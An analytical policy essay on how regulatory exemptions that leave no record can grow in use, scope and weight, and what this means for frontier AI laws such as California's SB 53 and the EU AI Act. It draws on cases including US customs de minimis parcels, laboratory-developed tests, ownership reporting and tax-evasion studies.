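# How Unmonitored Exemptions Grow, and What That Means for AI Safety Rules

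## What exemptions are and when one counts as unmonitored

An exemption, also called a carve-out, is a provision that frees some actors or activities from a duty that would otherwise apply. Most laws that regulate business contain exemptions. In *Unrules Can Unravel Business Regulations*, Coglianese, Scheffler and Walters group exemptions with waivers and similar relief as "unrules". They found them throughout US federal law and doubt that rules could work without them.

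The AI laws that governments have written since 2024 exempt, or put lighter duties on, scientific research, small developers, open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) and systems that a company uses only on its own premises. Some of these exemptions leave a trace that officials can see, but others don't. An exemption that leaves no trace could come to cover far more activity than lawmakers expected without anyone outside the companies noticing. It is hard to find out whether this tends to happen, because the exemptions of most interest produce the least data.

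### An exemption and its neighbours

Suppose a company has trained a powerful new language model. Before selling it, the company has 300 of its own engineers use it to write and run code in their daily work, to learn what the model can do and where it fails. Suppose also that the law requires developers to assess such a model for catastrophic risks and publish the result before anyone uses it, but another clause lifts that duty for use by a developer's own staff. That clause is an exemption because the company, the model and the use all fall within the law, and the duty would apply without the clause.

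An exclusion from scope applies earlier, before any duty arises. If the law covers only language models, a company that has built a chess program has no duty to be exempted from. The difference between an exemption and an exclusion is partly a matter of drafting. A legislature can write "developers must report, except on internal tests", or it can define its key term so that the duty doesn't cover internal tests. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, uses a definition. It defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. A company's own engineers are not third parties, so giving them the model does not trigger the report that a public release would. The effect on the company is the same whether the law uses an exception or a definition. When an activity carries the kind of risk a law addresses, and only a definition keeps the duty from applying,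 it makes sense to treat the definition as an exemption.

A size threshold is an exclusion defined by a number, and SB 53 has two. A developer that trains a model using more than 10^26 computing operations is a "frontier developer", and a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates, is a "large frontier developer" with heavier duties. If the company in the example took in $400 million last year, it is exempt from the heavier duties without having to ask anyone. Unlike with most exemptions, a firm may have some control over whether it qualifies.

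To get a waiver, a company must write to the regulator and explain why the duty makes no sense in its case, and an official then grants or refuses the request. The letter is a record, so the regulator always knows about the waiver. The public may not know, because, as Coglianese and colleagues point out, agencies' waivers often escape the transparency requirements that apply when agencies impose a duty.

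Under a safe harbour, someone who takes certain listed steps counts as having complied or is protected from liability. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the Illinois General Assembly that February, would have shielded a developer from liability for critical harms its model caused, so long as the developer had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. The staff-use exemption, by contrast, does not require a company to take any steps in return.

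An exemption gives a company the right not to comply with a rule, but a regulator's decision not to enforce the rule does not. For example, only California's Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53. If the Attorney General let a missing document pass, the company would still have broken the law, and a later Attorney General might be stricter about the next one.

### Degrees of visibility

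How much a regulator can see of an exemption's use depends on what the user has to do before relying on it. The table lists five possibilities, from least to most visible, for the company whose engineers are trying out the new model.

| What the user must do | In the example | What the regulator learns | Unmonitored? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Managers hand out the model and write nothing down | Nothing, and there is no document to find later | Yes |
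| Keep a record | The company files a memo on why the test qualifies | Nothing, unless it asks | Yes |
| Notify the regulator | The company tells the agency that staff are using the model | That the use is happening, in the company's own words | No |
| Enter a public register | The company adds the test to an open list | The same, and so do rivals, journalists and researchers | No |
| Get prior approval | The engineers wait until the agency agrees | The plan, before the use begins, with a chance to refuse | No |

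An unmonitored exemption is one that a company can use without any notice, register entry or approval that would show a regulator it is in use. An exemption recorded only in a memo in the company's own files is still unmonitored. The memo is useful because an investigator can demand it and because writing it may make someone think, but the investigator must first know there is something to ask about. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) finds this problem in a proposed US federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Officials could demand a company's code, data and model weights, but they would already need to know which companies to look at, and a system used only inside a company gives no outward sign of its existence.

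Existing AI laws contain examples of the more visible arrangements. California may let a developer meet its incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal standard, provided the developer first gives notice by declaring this to the state's Office of Emergency Services. California and New York differ on whether large developers need approval to change the schedule for the summaries of internal risk they owe every three months. In California, a company can choose another reasonable schedule and tell the state in writing, while under the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the state office has to agree to the change. New York will also publish a register of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements with it, but, as Kwon and Casper note, this register does not identify the systems those companies run internally.

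The scale ranks only what the regulator learns, and the public can learn less from an approval buried in a confidential file than from an entry on an open list. "Monitored" is also a low bar, because a notice can be true but too vague to be useful. Both California and New York will receive summaries from developers, without the underlying test data and, on Kwon and Casper's reading, without any independent way to verify them.

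An exemption is self-declared if its user alone decides whether the conditions hold. This is separate from whether anyone else knows about the decision. The company might judge for itself that its staff trial counts as a test and still have to tell the agency. It might also tell no one, in which case a mistaken or convenient reading of the conditions could last for years.

### Losing the duty and losing the report

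Substantive legal duties require a company to do something about a risk, such as testing a model or guarding its weights against theft. Reporting duties require the company to tell someone. An exemption can remove the substantive duties and keep the reporting duties, or it can remove both.

Suppose the exemption for staff use spares the company the full risk assessment but still requires it to tell the agency that 300 engineers have the model and to report any serious accident. The agency can then count how many firms rely on the exemption, watch what goes wrong, and go back to the legislature if it has reason to. If the exemption instead lifts every duty in the law, the company saves only a little more effort, and the agency loses the evidence it needs to judge whether the exemption was a good idea.

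SB 53's exemption for internal use is monitored for some developers and unmonitored for others. A frontier developer need not publish a report when it gives a model to its own engineers. If its revenue is above $500 million, it must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident", and the reporting form has to record whether internal use was involved. So if a frontier developer with $400 million in revenue uses a model internally, the exemption is unmonitored, because the state learns of the use only if a critical safety incident occurs. For a developer with $600 million in revenue, the exemption is monitored, at least thinly, through the summaries it must send.

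The European Union's research exemption goes further. The EU AI Act, including its reporting duties, does not apply to systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Putting a system into service means supplying it for first use, including the provider's own use.

### The case for exemptions

Duties take time to carry out, and internal systems change much more often than products do. Kwon and Casper observe that companies can fine-tune these systems continuously, with no release dates to separate versions. As a hypothetical example, if a company updates the model its staff use four times a week and each update requires a 40-hour assessment, it will spend over 8,000 hours a year, or about four full-time jobs, mostly describing models that no customer will use. The duties may also be the wrong ones. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trust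 but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, that acting too early can entrench policies that do not work, though they also see serious risk in delay.

There is also a case for exempting research, because developers find out whether a model is dangerous by testing it and can't give a full account of the dangers before anyone has tried it. California and New York both define "deploy" to exclude giving a model to a third party mainly to develop or evaluate it. Without that exclusion, a company would have to publish a release report before outside safety testers could examine an unfinished model, and some companies would skip the outside testers.

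Compliance has fixed costs, which weigh more heavily on small firms. A programme that costs $2 million a year takes 0.4 percent of revenue at a company earning $500 million and 20 percent at one earning $10 million. Rules that ignore this difference protect incumbents. The California Legislature listed "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" among its aims, but conceded in the same findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that more legislation may then be needed.

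Confidentiality matters because a report can itself do harm. A written account of how a model got around its safeguards, or of how a company protects unreleased weights, would help a thief. For this reason, California's legislators exempted reports on internal use from public records requests.

Finally, exempting trivial cases leaves regulators time for serious ones. If an agency with a dozen staff receives ten thousand routine notices, a serious one may go unread among them.

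These are good reasons, and anyone who wants to abolish exemptions has to answer them, but they are mostly not reasons for *unmonitored* exemptions. Confidentiality is an objection to a public register, but hardly to a private notice. The needs of research are an objection to waiting months for approval. Small firms have trouble with expensive duties, and a one-page form is not expensive. The argument from attention does favour not reporting some things to the regulator at all. So, to a degree, does fear, because a notice may invite questions, and a small laboratory without a lawyer might drop a project rather than file one. The strength of these last two arguments depends on the number of likely notices. That number could be enormous for everyday software, but it would be small for models above 10^26 operations, because few companies can afford to train them.

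### The AI rules as of December 2026

**The EU AI Act and its code of practice.** Of the AI systems it permits, the Act puts the heaviest duties on "high-risk" ones, which are those used for listed sensitive purposes, such as hiring or credit, or built into regulated products. Separate duties have applied to providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and a code of practice published in July 2025 sets out ways to meet them. The high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties for AI in regulated products start in 2028.

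The governor signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it is in force. Large frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. All frontier developers must publish a report with each new model they release and notify the state of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

New York's governor signed the **Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act** in December 2025 and, on 27 March 2026, amendments that brought it close to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's analysis. The act allows 72 hours for incident reports and gives a new office in the Department of Financial Services broad power to write rules, which California's agency lacks.

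**The Illinois frontier law.** On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI safety law and the first to require an independent audit every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A bipartisan draft bill would override all three state laws for three years if Congress passed it, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (June 2026).

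**The US federal testing framework.** An executive order of 2 June 2026 told officials to design a scheme under which developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was final, but had not published it by 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Because the scheme is voluntary, developers have no duty to take part, so staying out is not an exemption in the strict sense.

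## Three ways an exemption can grow, with measured cases

The frontier AI laws are too new for anyone to know how companies will use their exemptions. Exemptions in other fields have existed for longer, and a few have been measured.

An exemption grows in use when more actors or transactions rely on it while its wording stays the same. It grows in scope when an amendment or a new interpretation makes it cover more kinds of case. It grows in weight when changes in the world make the exempt activity matter more, with no change to the wording. An exemption for models that only a developer's own staff use could grow in all three ways. Its use would grow if ten more developers started relying on it, its scope would grow if the legislature extended it to outside contractors, and its weight would grow if the same 300 engineers carried on as before but with a model that could now find and exploit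 flaws in banking software.

Anyone can track growth in scope by reading the law as it changes. Tracking growth in use requires counting the users, and tracking growth in weight requires knowing what they are doing and what harm it could cause. So when use of an exemption leaves no record, its use and weight can grow unnoticed.

### Low-value parcels

The best-measured case is the "de minimis" exemption, a customs rule under which the United States for decades let in small import shipments free of duty. The Congressional Research Service's *Imports and the Section 321 (De Minimis) Exemption* (2025) traces it to 1938, when Congress allowed customs officers to ignore the duty on goods worth $1 or less. The aim was to save the government money. A Treasury official later told Congress that customs should not be "spending a dollar to collect 50 cents". Congress raised the limit to $5 in 1978,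 $200 in 1993 and $800 in 2016. In 1993 it also changed the limit from a maximum to a minimum, so the Treasury could no longer set a lower one.

Except for 2024, the counts in the table come from U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Entry of Low-Value Shipments* (2025), a proposal to collect more data on parcels. The 2024 data come from the agency's *Indefinite Suspension of the De Minimis Exemption for Mail Shipments* (2026).

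| Fiscal year | Exempt parcels | Duty-free limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 139 million | $200 |
| 2017 | nearly 325 million | $800 |
| 2022 | 685 million | $800 |
| 2023 | more than 1 billion | $800 |
| 2024 | more than 1.36 billion | $800 |

Some of this is clearly growth in use. Between 2013 and 2015, before the limit changed, the number of parcels rose from about 120 million to 153 million, according to the Congressional Research Service, whose figures are slightly higher than customs' own. From 2017 to 2024, the number quadrupled while the limit stayed at $800.

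The jump from 2015 to 2017 reflects both greater use of the exemption and its wider scope. The 2015 figure covers parcels worth up to $200, and the 2017 figure covers parcels worth up to $800. Some of the roughly 185 million extra parcels will have contained goods that people were already importing and paying duty on.

The higher limit probably explains less of the later boom than one might expect. The average exempt parcel in fiscal 2023 was worth $54, so at most 27 percent of parcels can have been worth $200 or more. A larger share would have raised the average above $54 even if all the other parcels were worth nothing. Customs cleared more than a billion parcels that year, so at least 730 million were under the old $200 limit, more than five times the 2015 total. These figures rely on declared values, which U.S. Customs and Border Protection says many senders understated. The limit also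 applied to everything one person imported in a day, so raising it let a shopper receive several cheap parcels under the exemption even if their combined value exceeded the old limit.

Online shopping looks like the main cause, but U.S. Customs and Border Protection has never said what share of the growth it accounts for. From 2013 to 2022 the number of exempt parcels rose by 470 percent while the value of all US imports, after inflation, rose by 14 percent, so growth in trade generally can't explain the increase. Retailers built businesses on sending single orders straight from Chinese suppliers to American homes. *U.S. Section 321 Imports Surge*, a US International Trade Commission briefing by Serletis, reports that the clothing seller Shein's US revenue grew from under $500 million in 2018 to over $3 billion in 2022. Customs and Border Protection also lists the $800 limit, the pandemic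 and a new electronic filing system among the causes.

Customs launched that filing system in 2019 as a voluntary trial. Importers who used it gave customs more information, including a tariff code, and their parcels often cleared the same day instead of waiting up to eight days. The trial also opened the exemption for the first time to goods on which other agencies require data, so the exemption's scope widened a second time while the dollar limit stayed the same. Its weight grew too, because new tariffs applied even to cheap goods, so each exempt parcel cost the Treasury more.

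The exemption was partly monitored, which is why the figures in the table above exist. Courier manifests listed each parcel's sender, recipient, country of origin, description, quantity, weight and value. They carried no tariff code and often failed to identify the actual seller, the final recipient or the contents. For mail, nobody prepared a customs entry, and officers had only the papers attached to the package. Customs therefore knew roughly how many parcels were using the exemption but much less about whether they qualified for it. Because customs was counting parcels during the tenfold growth, this case can't show that a lack of monitoring makes exemptions grow.

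President Trump suspended the exemption for goods from China and Hong Kong in May 2025 and for goods from everywhere else in August. In July 2025 Congress repealed it for commercial shipments, effective July 2027. The Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the emergency law behind the president's tariffs did not authorise them, but it did not rule on the suspension, and a new order continued the suspension the same day. In June 2026 U.S. Customs and Border Protection suspended the exemption indefinitely under its own powers. In January 2025 the agency had proposed keeping the exemption and asking for more data, but by 2026 it had rejected that option, saying that data would bring in no duty and would give officials more work.

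Parcels fell from 1.3 billion in 2024 to 942.5 million in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's E-Commerce Exports and U.S. De Minimis Policies* (2026). Customs collected over $1 billion in duties on low-cost shipments between May and December 2025.

### Ballast water and laboratory tests

An exemption can become more important without any rise in the number of users. In 1973 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) exempted ships from its water pollution rules because, as one of its officials later put it, "we thought that was not an important area to deal with". *Unrules* (Coglianese, Scheffler and Walters, 2021) describes how ships entering the Great Lakes released ballast water for decades, bringing in zebra mussels, which spread out of control and clog municipal pipes. One estimate puts the cost of contaminated discharges from ships across the United States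 at up to $17 billion a year as of 1995. The damage from the mussels could grow without more ships using the exemption, because a species that takes hold can multiply by itself. It is hard to say how much the exemption's importance grew over time and how much the EPA had misjudged it from the start. In 2008 a federal appeals court upheld an order striking the exemption down.

The exemption for laboratory-developed medical tests, which a laboratory designs, makes and uses itself, grew more slowly. Congress gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) broad power over medical devices in 1976. The FDA considered these tests devices but mostly left them alone, because at that time they tended to be simple tests that hospital laboratories ran for local patients. By the 2020s, national companies were taking samples from all over the country and running genetic tests that doctors used to choose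 cancer treatments. A wrong result could now do far more damage, though the FDA's policy had not been rewritten.

The use of such tests surely grew as well, but nobody can say by how much. Laboratories did not have to register the tests with the FDA or get its approval, so the agency had no list of them. When it set out to regulate them in 2023, it had to estimate their number at roughly 80,000 tests in about 1,200 laboratories, and there is no count from 1976 to compare with that estimate.

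In May 2024 the FDA issued a rule that would have ended its leniency in stages over four years. A federal judge in Texas struck the rule down on 31 March 2025. The judge held that a test that a laboratory's professionals design and perform is a service, not a device, so Congress had never given the FDA power over it. (Laboratories still have to meet federal quality standards under a separate law.) The FDA had believed that it was choosing not to enforce its rules and could start whenever the tests became important enough. Under the ruling, only Congress could give it that power. A regulator that leaves an activity alone while it is small may discover only after the activity has grown that it has no power to regulate it.

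### Exemptions that officials chose to widen

The Paperwork Reduction Act requires US government agencies to get the White House budget office's approval before sending the public a new form or survey. An agency must first invite comments for 60 days, then submit the form to the office and take comments for at least another 30 days. Approval lasts for three years at most. Congress has been exempting particular programmes from this process.

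Mechanick (2025), in *Don't just poke holes in the PRA*, counted the exemptions by searching for bills that mention the Act or its place in the US Code, then having each one read to check that it contained an exemption. From 2013 to 2018, members of Congress introduced 56 bills with exemptions and enacted 8. From 2019 to 2024, they introduced 241 and enacted 16.

The doubling in enacted bills, from 8 to 16, is weaker evidence than it sounds. If Congress had passed them at a constant rate, a split at least this uneven would still occur by chance about 15 percent of the time. The surge in bills introduced is much too large to attribute to chance, but introducing a bill takes little effort, and the share that became law fell from 14 percent to 7. The count also gives an exemption for one survey the same weight as an exemption for an entire programme.

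Even so, the law now contains more of these exemptions than it did, which is growth in scope. Growth in use is harder to measure because there is no central list of the forms and surveys that escape review. Even the budget office will struggle to keep track of them, and an agency might have relied on a given exemption fifty times or never. Mechanick also suggests that one reason for the trend is that the Act works badly, because the comment periods add months and rarely produce useful comments. Lawmakers who can't agree on how to repair a bad rule may exempt their favourite programmes from it instead.

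Company ownership reporting shows how far a single decision can expand an exemption's scope. The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed at the start of 2021, required companies to report the people who really own or control them to the Treasury, to make it harder for criminals to hide behind shell companies, which exist only on paper. The Act exempted 23 categories of organisation, such as banks and insurers, mostly because some other authority already collected similar information about them. It also allowed the Treasury to add exemptions if two other departments agreed and the missing reports would not be highly useful to law enforcement.

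In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States from its reporting rule. According to GAO's *Corporate Transparency* (2026), a review by Congress's audit office, the Treasury expected about 32.6 million companies to report under the earlier rule and about 20,000 under the new one. The exemption removed over 99 percent of the companies expected to report. None of them had changed its behaviour or size to qualify.

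The Treasury wanted to spare legitimate businesses the burden, and most of those 32 million companies surely are legitimate. But the older exemptions were based on the idea that the information existed elsewhere, and for the companies exempted in 2025 it often doesn't. Most states collect the names of a corporation's officers or directors, who may not be its real owners. A foreigner can set up an American company about as easily as a resident, and that company now reports nothing. GAO recommended that the Treasury identify ways to deal with the resulting risk of financial crime, and the Treasury disagreed.

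The Treasury announced the change in a published rule that included the numbers. The case shows what can happen when an agency that can add exemptions on its own comes to dislike the duty. This is a different danger from slow growth that nobody notices.

### Counting exemptions across federal law

Coglianese and colleagues made the broadest attempt to learn how exemptions behave in general, which individual cases can't show. They used a computer to count words in federal statutes and regulations. They chose five words that usually lift a duty (waive, exclude, except, exempt and variance) and five words or phrases that usually impose one (shall, must, may not, prohibited and required), along with related forms such as "waiver". To check the method, two coders with legal training read 150 occurrences in context and found that 95 percent meant what the researchers had assumed.

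Federal statutes contained one word that lifts a duty for every 6.5 that impose one. The ratio was 1 to 5.9 in the Code of Federal Regulations, which holds the binding text of agencies' rules. Tax regulations had the highest proportion of words that lift duties, at about 1 to 3.

Between 2005 and 2017, words that lift duties became about 20 percent more common in the Code and words that impose duties became 23 percent more common, so the ratio between them barely changed. In the Federal Register, where agencies publish new rules together with explanations and notices, the share of duty-lifting words has risen since 1936, but much of that text isn't binding. A strong general tendency for exemptions to outgrow the rules around them ought to appear in the Code, but the ratio there shows no sign of one.

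This is modest evidence against such a tendency, because a word count misses a lot. When Congress changed $200 to $800, it added none of the ten words. The sentence that exempted 32 million companies from reporting their owners would have added two or three. The method also measures only the text of the law, so it can't detect growth in use or in weight.

Coglianese and colleagues also searched the Federal Register and found an average of 567 notices of waivers or exemptions a year. But few agencies have to publish these decisions, and the researchers call a full count "an enormous, even impossible, project".

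### The exemptions that nobody wrote about

Almost all the cases above are known because they grew. Customs repeatedly counted parcels because the volume was overwhelming its officers. The FDA estimated the number of laboratory tests after it decided there were too many to ignore. The exemption that lets American food companies decide for themselves that an ingredient is safe became well known after critics noticed how heavily it was being used. Nobody has a reason to write a report about an exemption that ten firms used in 1990 and nine use today. Even if only one exemption in a hundred grew, a list of well-known exemptions could look much like this one.

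Some exemptions have stayed small, including several in the customs law. The parcel limit was $1 from 1938 until 1978, while inflation cut its value by more than three-quarters. In the early 1950s the Treasury asked Congress to raise the limit. Congress refused because it feared that foreign mail-order firms would exploit a higher one, which happened about sixty years later.

The same law has separate exemptions for gifts, with a limit of $100, and for goods that travellers bring with them, with a limit of $200. Both limits (apart from a higher one for gifts from certain islands) date from 1993. Prices have more than doubled since, so both exemptions now cover less than they did. Both remained in force when the parcel exemption was suspended. The same agency administers all three, but only the parcel exemption grew sharply. Outside customs law, the yearly exemptions for methyl bromide, a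 pesticide that damages the ozone layer, shrank almost to nothing.

An exemption's text may not show how large the exemption is in practice. While the limit was $1, the exemption was shrinking every year on paper, but it had grown fivefold in at least one New York post office. The Congressional Research Service recounts that in 1948 the consultants McKinsey found the office letting in packages worth up to about $5 without duty. No law or regulation allowed this, but the staff couldn't process so many packages any other way.

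A fair test would begin with exemptions recorded before anyone knew how they would turn out, such as those in the 2005 Code of Federal Regulations. Researchers could pick several hundred at random, including dull ones and ones that lawmakers later repealed, and follow each for twenty years. They would need to sort the exemptions at the outset by whether using them leaves a trace that a regulator can see. With 200 exemptions in each group, they could reliably detect a difference of about 14 percentage points in the share that had grown, but could easily miss a smaller one.

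Growth in scope would be easy to measure, because researchers can compare one year's text with the next. To measure growth in use, they would have to compare the exempt activity with the whole field, since an exemption that covers twice as many firms in an industry that has also doubled still covers the same share. To measure growth in weight, they would need to choose a measure of harm or money in advance, or they would be judging in hindsight which exemptions had come to matter.

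Invisible exemptions are expensive to study because the regulator's own files don't contain the numbers. Researchers would have to survey firms, inspect a sample of them, or find records of the activity kept for other purposes, such as tax returns or shipping records. They would need to do this at both the start and the end of the period. The FDA's figure of 80,000 laboratory tests comes from a first count made only after problems had appeared, so it gives a total but can't show how fast that total grew.

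## Why an unreported exemption might grow, premise by premise

With so few counts to go on, the claim that unmonitored exemptions grow rests largely on an argument about incentives:

1. Exempt status is worth money.
2. Companies can relabel some regulated activity so that it fits the exemption.
3. When nobody has to report using the exemption, regulators seldom find wrongful claims.
4. Other companies copy what goes unpunished.
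5. Officials who lack data cannot justify narrowing the exemption.
6. So the exemption grows.

Only the premise about copying describes a change over time. The others explain why use of the exemption might be high and stay high.

### Exempt status is worth money

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) collects estimates that making an AI system comply with the EU AI Act could cost as much as €400,000, or add up to 17 percent to its development costs. A company that already tests its models carefully might save only some paperwork by being exempt, and some customers may prefer a supplier that complies. But the premise can hold even if only some companies gain much, because those with the most to save are the most likely to look for an exemption.

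Fines are a bigger difficulty, because the Act's top fine is €35 million or 7 percent of global revenue. A company that broke the law to save €400,000 would lose money on average if its chance of paying €35 million were above about 1.1 percent. Outright evasion therefore makes financial sense only if the company is nearly certain to get away with it, and an arguably legal way to avoid complying is much more attractive.

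### Companies can relabel activity to fit

Legal scholars call such conduct "avoision", a blend of "avoidance" (lawful) and "evasion" (unlawful). Yew and colleagues count conduct as avoision if it complies with the letter of the law, runs against the law's intent and leaves the actor better off than full compliance would. Suppose a law exempts models that only a developer's own staff use. A developer would be engaging in avoision if it gave a client's 2,000 employees valid one-dollar contracts so that they counted as its own staff.

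Yew and colleagues sort avoision under the AI Act by the part of the law it targets.

| Target | Aim | Older example | Possible example under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Stay outside the law altogether | When the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, seed producers altered crops with radiation and chemicals instead | Run the system abroad and have a person there turn its output into a decision about someone in the EU |
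| Exemptions | Fit inside an exemption | Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for research | Recast commercial work as research or as an open-source project |
| Categories | Land in a category with lighter duties | Chrysler designed a small car in 2001 to count as a light truck | Present a teaching system as a general-purpose model that happens to be useful in schools |

The right-hand column is mostly prediction. Yew and colleagues found little documented avoision of the Act, which was still new when they wrote, and they point out that courts may reject some of these readings. In patent law, American courts have rejected several defendants' attempts to pass off money-making work as experimental use. But a judge can reject a label only if someone brings a case, and outsiders have little reason to suspect there is a case to bring when an exemption is unmonitored.

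There is good evidence from Austria that people relabel when it is easy. Austrian employees can deduct a commuting allowance from their income, and the amount jumps when the commute passes 20, 40 and 60 kilometres. Employees tell their employer which bracket applies. Employers were supposed to check but mostly didn't, and the tax authorities rarely did either. Pätzold and Winner (2016), in *Taking the High Road?*, used tax records from 1995 to 2005 and estimated the driving distances of about 500,000 commuters from their postcodes. Around 30 percent of claims were too high. People who lived within 2 kilometres of the next bracket were about 50 percentage points more likely to overclaim than people more than 10 kilometres from it, while age, sex and nationality made little difference. Postcodes give only rough distances, which matters near a bracket boundary, but exact addresses for about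 3,500 employees of one large retailer confirmed the findings.

### Regulators seldom find wrongful claims that nobody reports

Tax research supports this premise too. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2010) describes a Danish experiment with over 40,000 taxpayers. People evaded tax on 0.3 percent of the income that someone else also reported to the authorities, and on 37 percent of the income that only they reported.

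A notice that a company files about its own exemption is more like income that only the taxpayer reports. The Austrian tax office could see every commuter's claim, and many were still wrong. So the premise is stronger for exemptions where nobody independent supplies or checks the facts than for those that only lack a reporting form.

It also leaves out other ways a regulator can find out. A rival may complain, an employee may talk to a journalist, or an accident may bring in investigators. These work well when a product is on sale and anyone can examine it. But when a model never leaves the company, the regulator depends largely on employees, who may risk their jobs by speaking.

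### Others copy what goes unpunished

To test whether overclaiming spreads, Pätzold and Winner followed about 18,700 commuters who changed employers within the same postcode area and didn't move house. Their commutes barely changed, so an honest claim would seldom have changed either. Commuters who joined a firm where overclaiming was 10 percentage points more common became about 1 percentage point more likely to overclaim, but those who joined a more honest firm didn't become less likely to.

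The effect is small, but it runs in only one direction. If half of the movers went to firms with 10 points more overclaiming and half to firms with 10 points less, overclaiming among all the movers would rise by about half a point. The people who joined less honest firms didn't become more likely to claim two other deductions that employers also rarely checked. Pätzold and Winner take this as a hint, though not proof, that these people had learned a particular trick rather than become less honest in general.

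Companies may be different from commuters. They can copy only what they know about, and if the regulator can't see who uses an exemption, rivals may not be able to either. Engineers who change jobs and law firms that advise several developers do spread some of this knowledge. But companies, unlike most commuters, also have lawyers whose job is to reject questionable uses of an exemption.

### Officials without data cannot justify narrowing the exemption

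In the United States, an agency needs more evidence to impose duties than to lift them, and narrowing an exemption imposes duties. If an agency proposes a rule that would cost the economy $100 million or more a year, it must produce an economic analysis for the White House to review. Coglianese and colleagues report, based partly on conversations with former officials of the reviewing office, that an exemption saving companies the same amount does not trigger this requirement in practice. An official who wants to narrow an unmonitored exemption must therefore estimate costs and benefits without knowing who uses it.

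Outsiders are no better placed to make the case. Coglianese and colleagues randomly sampled 150 provisions that let agencies waive duties for businesses, 75 from federal statutes and 75 from regulations. Only 15 percent of the statutory provisions and 20 percent of the regulatory ones called for any disclosure about the waivers. For more than half of the 150 provisions, the researchers could find nothing online to show that a waiver was available.

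Although a lack of data makes an exemption harder to narrow, officials sometimes act on thin data, as the FDA did with laboratory tests. They also sometimes have good data and leave the exemption alone. Most new medical devices in the United States skip the full safety review because their makers show that they are "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market. The FDA receives an application for each one, so it knows how heavily companies use this route, yet only about 1 percent of devices go through the full review. David Kessler, a former head of the agency, has called the route a little loophole that became the rule.

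### A model of who relabels

As a simple model of the argument, suppose a law applies to 100 firms. Compliance costs the first firm $40,000 a year, the second $80,000, and so on up to $4 million for the last. A firm can instead spend $0.2 million on legal fees and reorganisation to relabel its activity as exempt. If the regulator discovers this, the firm pays a $5 million penalty.

A firm that weighs only money relabels when

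compliance cost > $0.2 million + (chance of discovery × $5 million).

If the chance of discovery is 5 percent, the right-hand side is $0.45 million, and the 89 firms with compliance costs above that relabel. If the chance is 50 percent, the right-hand side is $2.7 million, and 33 firms relabel. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Firms relabelling at a 5% chance | At a 50% chance |
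|---|---|---|
| Firms weigh only money | 89 | 33 |
| A firm that the regulator catches must also pay its full compliance cost | 89 | 0 |
| Courts uphold only half of the penalties | 92 | 64 |
| Every firm dislikes relabelling as much as losing $1 million | 64 | 8 |
| 60 firms, spread evenly across the range, refuse at any price | about 36 | about 13 |

In avoision, courts uphold only some of the penalties. If a law is so vague that firms win half their cases, detecting half of the relabelling firms deters no better than detecting a quarter under a clear law.

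The last two rows drop the assumption that firms weigh only money. That assumption is clearly too cynical for people, since about 70 percent of Austrian commuters' claims were not too high, even though overclaiming was easy and the tax office rarely caught anyone. The final row comes close to the Danish and Austrian rates, but only because 60 was chosen to match them, and nobody knows the right number for AI developers.

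But relying on conscience alone would be a mistake. NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, a summary of the Danish study, attributes low tax evasion in rich countries more to reporting by third parties than to moral reluctance. When Kleven and colleagues sent some Danish taxpayers letters threatening an audit, they also declared more income, and the effect was larger when the letter gave a higher chance of an audit.

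None of these numbers changes with time. If costs, penalties and the chance of discovery stay the same, 89 firms relabel in the first year and 89 in the tenth. There may be a rise at the start, while firms find out that the exemption exists, but it ends when every firm that would gain has relabelled. **The model predicts a high level of use, and a high level is not growth.**

American tax figures seem to show such a plateau. The tax agency, the IRS (2024), projected that taxpayers failed to pay $696 billion on time for 2022, $200 billion more than in 2014–2016. The economy had grown by a similar proportion, and the share of tax that people paid voluntarily and on time held steady at about 85 percent. But the IRS estimated that share largely by projecting forward the behaviour it found in audits of 2014–2016 returns, so the figure would hardly have moved if taxpayers had since become less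 honest. The IRS delayed an update due in autumn 2025, as Johnson complains in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*, a Tax Policy Center article.

### What could turn a high level into growth

Use can keep rising only if something in the model changes from year to year. One possibility is that wrongdoers make each other less likely to be caught. *The Tax Evasion Social Multiplier* (Galbiati and Zanella, 2012) studied audits of about 80,000 small businesses and professionals in Italy, where a rise in evasion overstretches the local auditors. It estimated that an initial change in concealed income roughly triples once everyone has responded, as long as the tax authority doesn't adjust its auditing resources.

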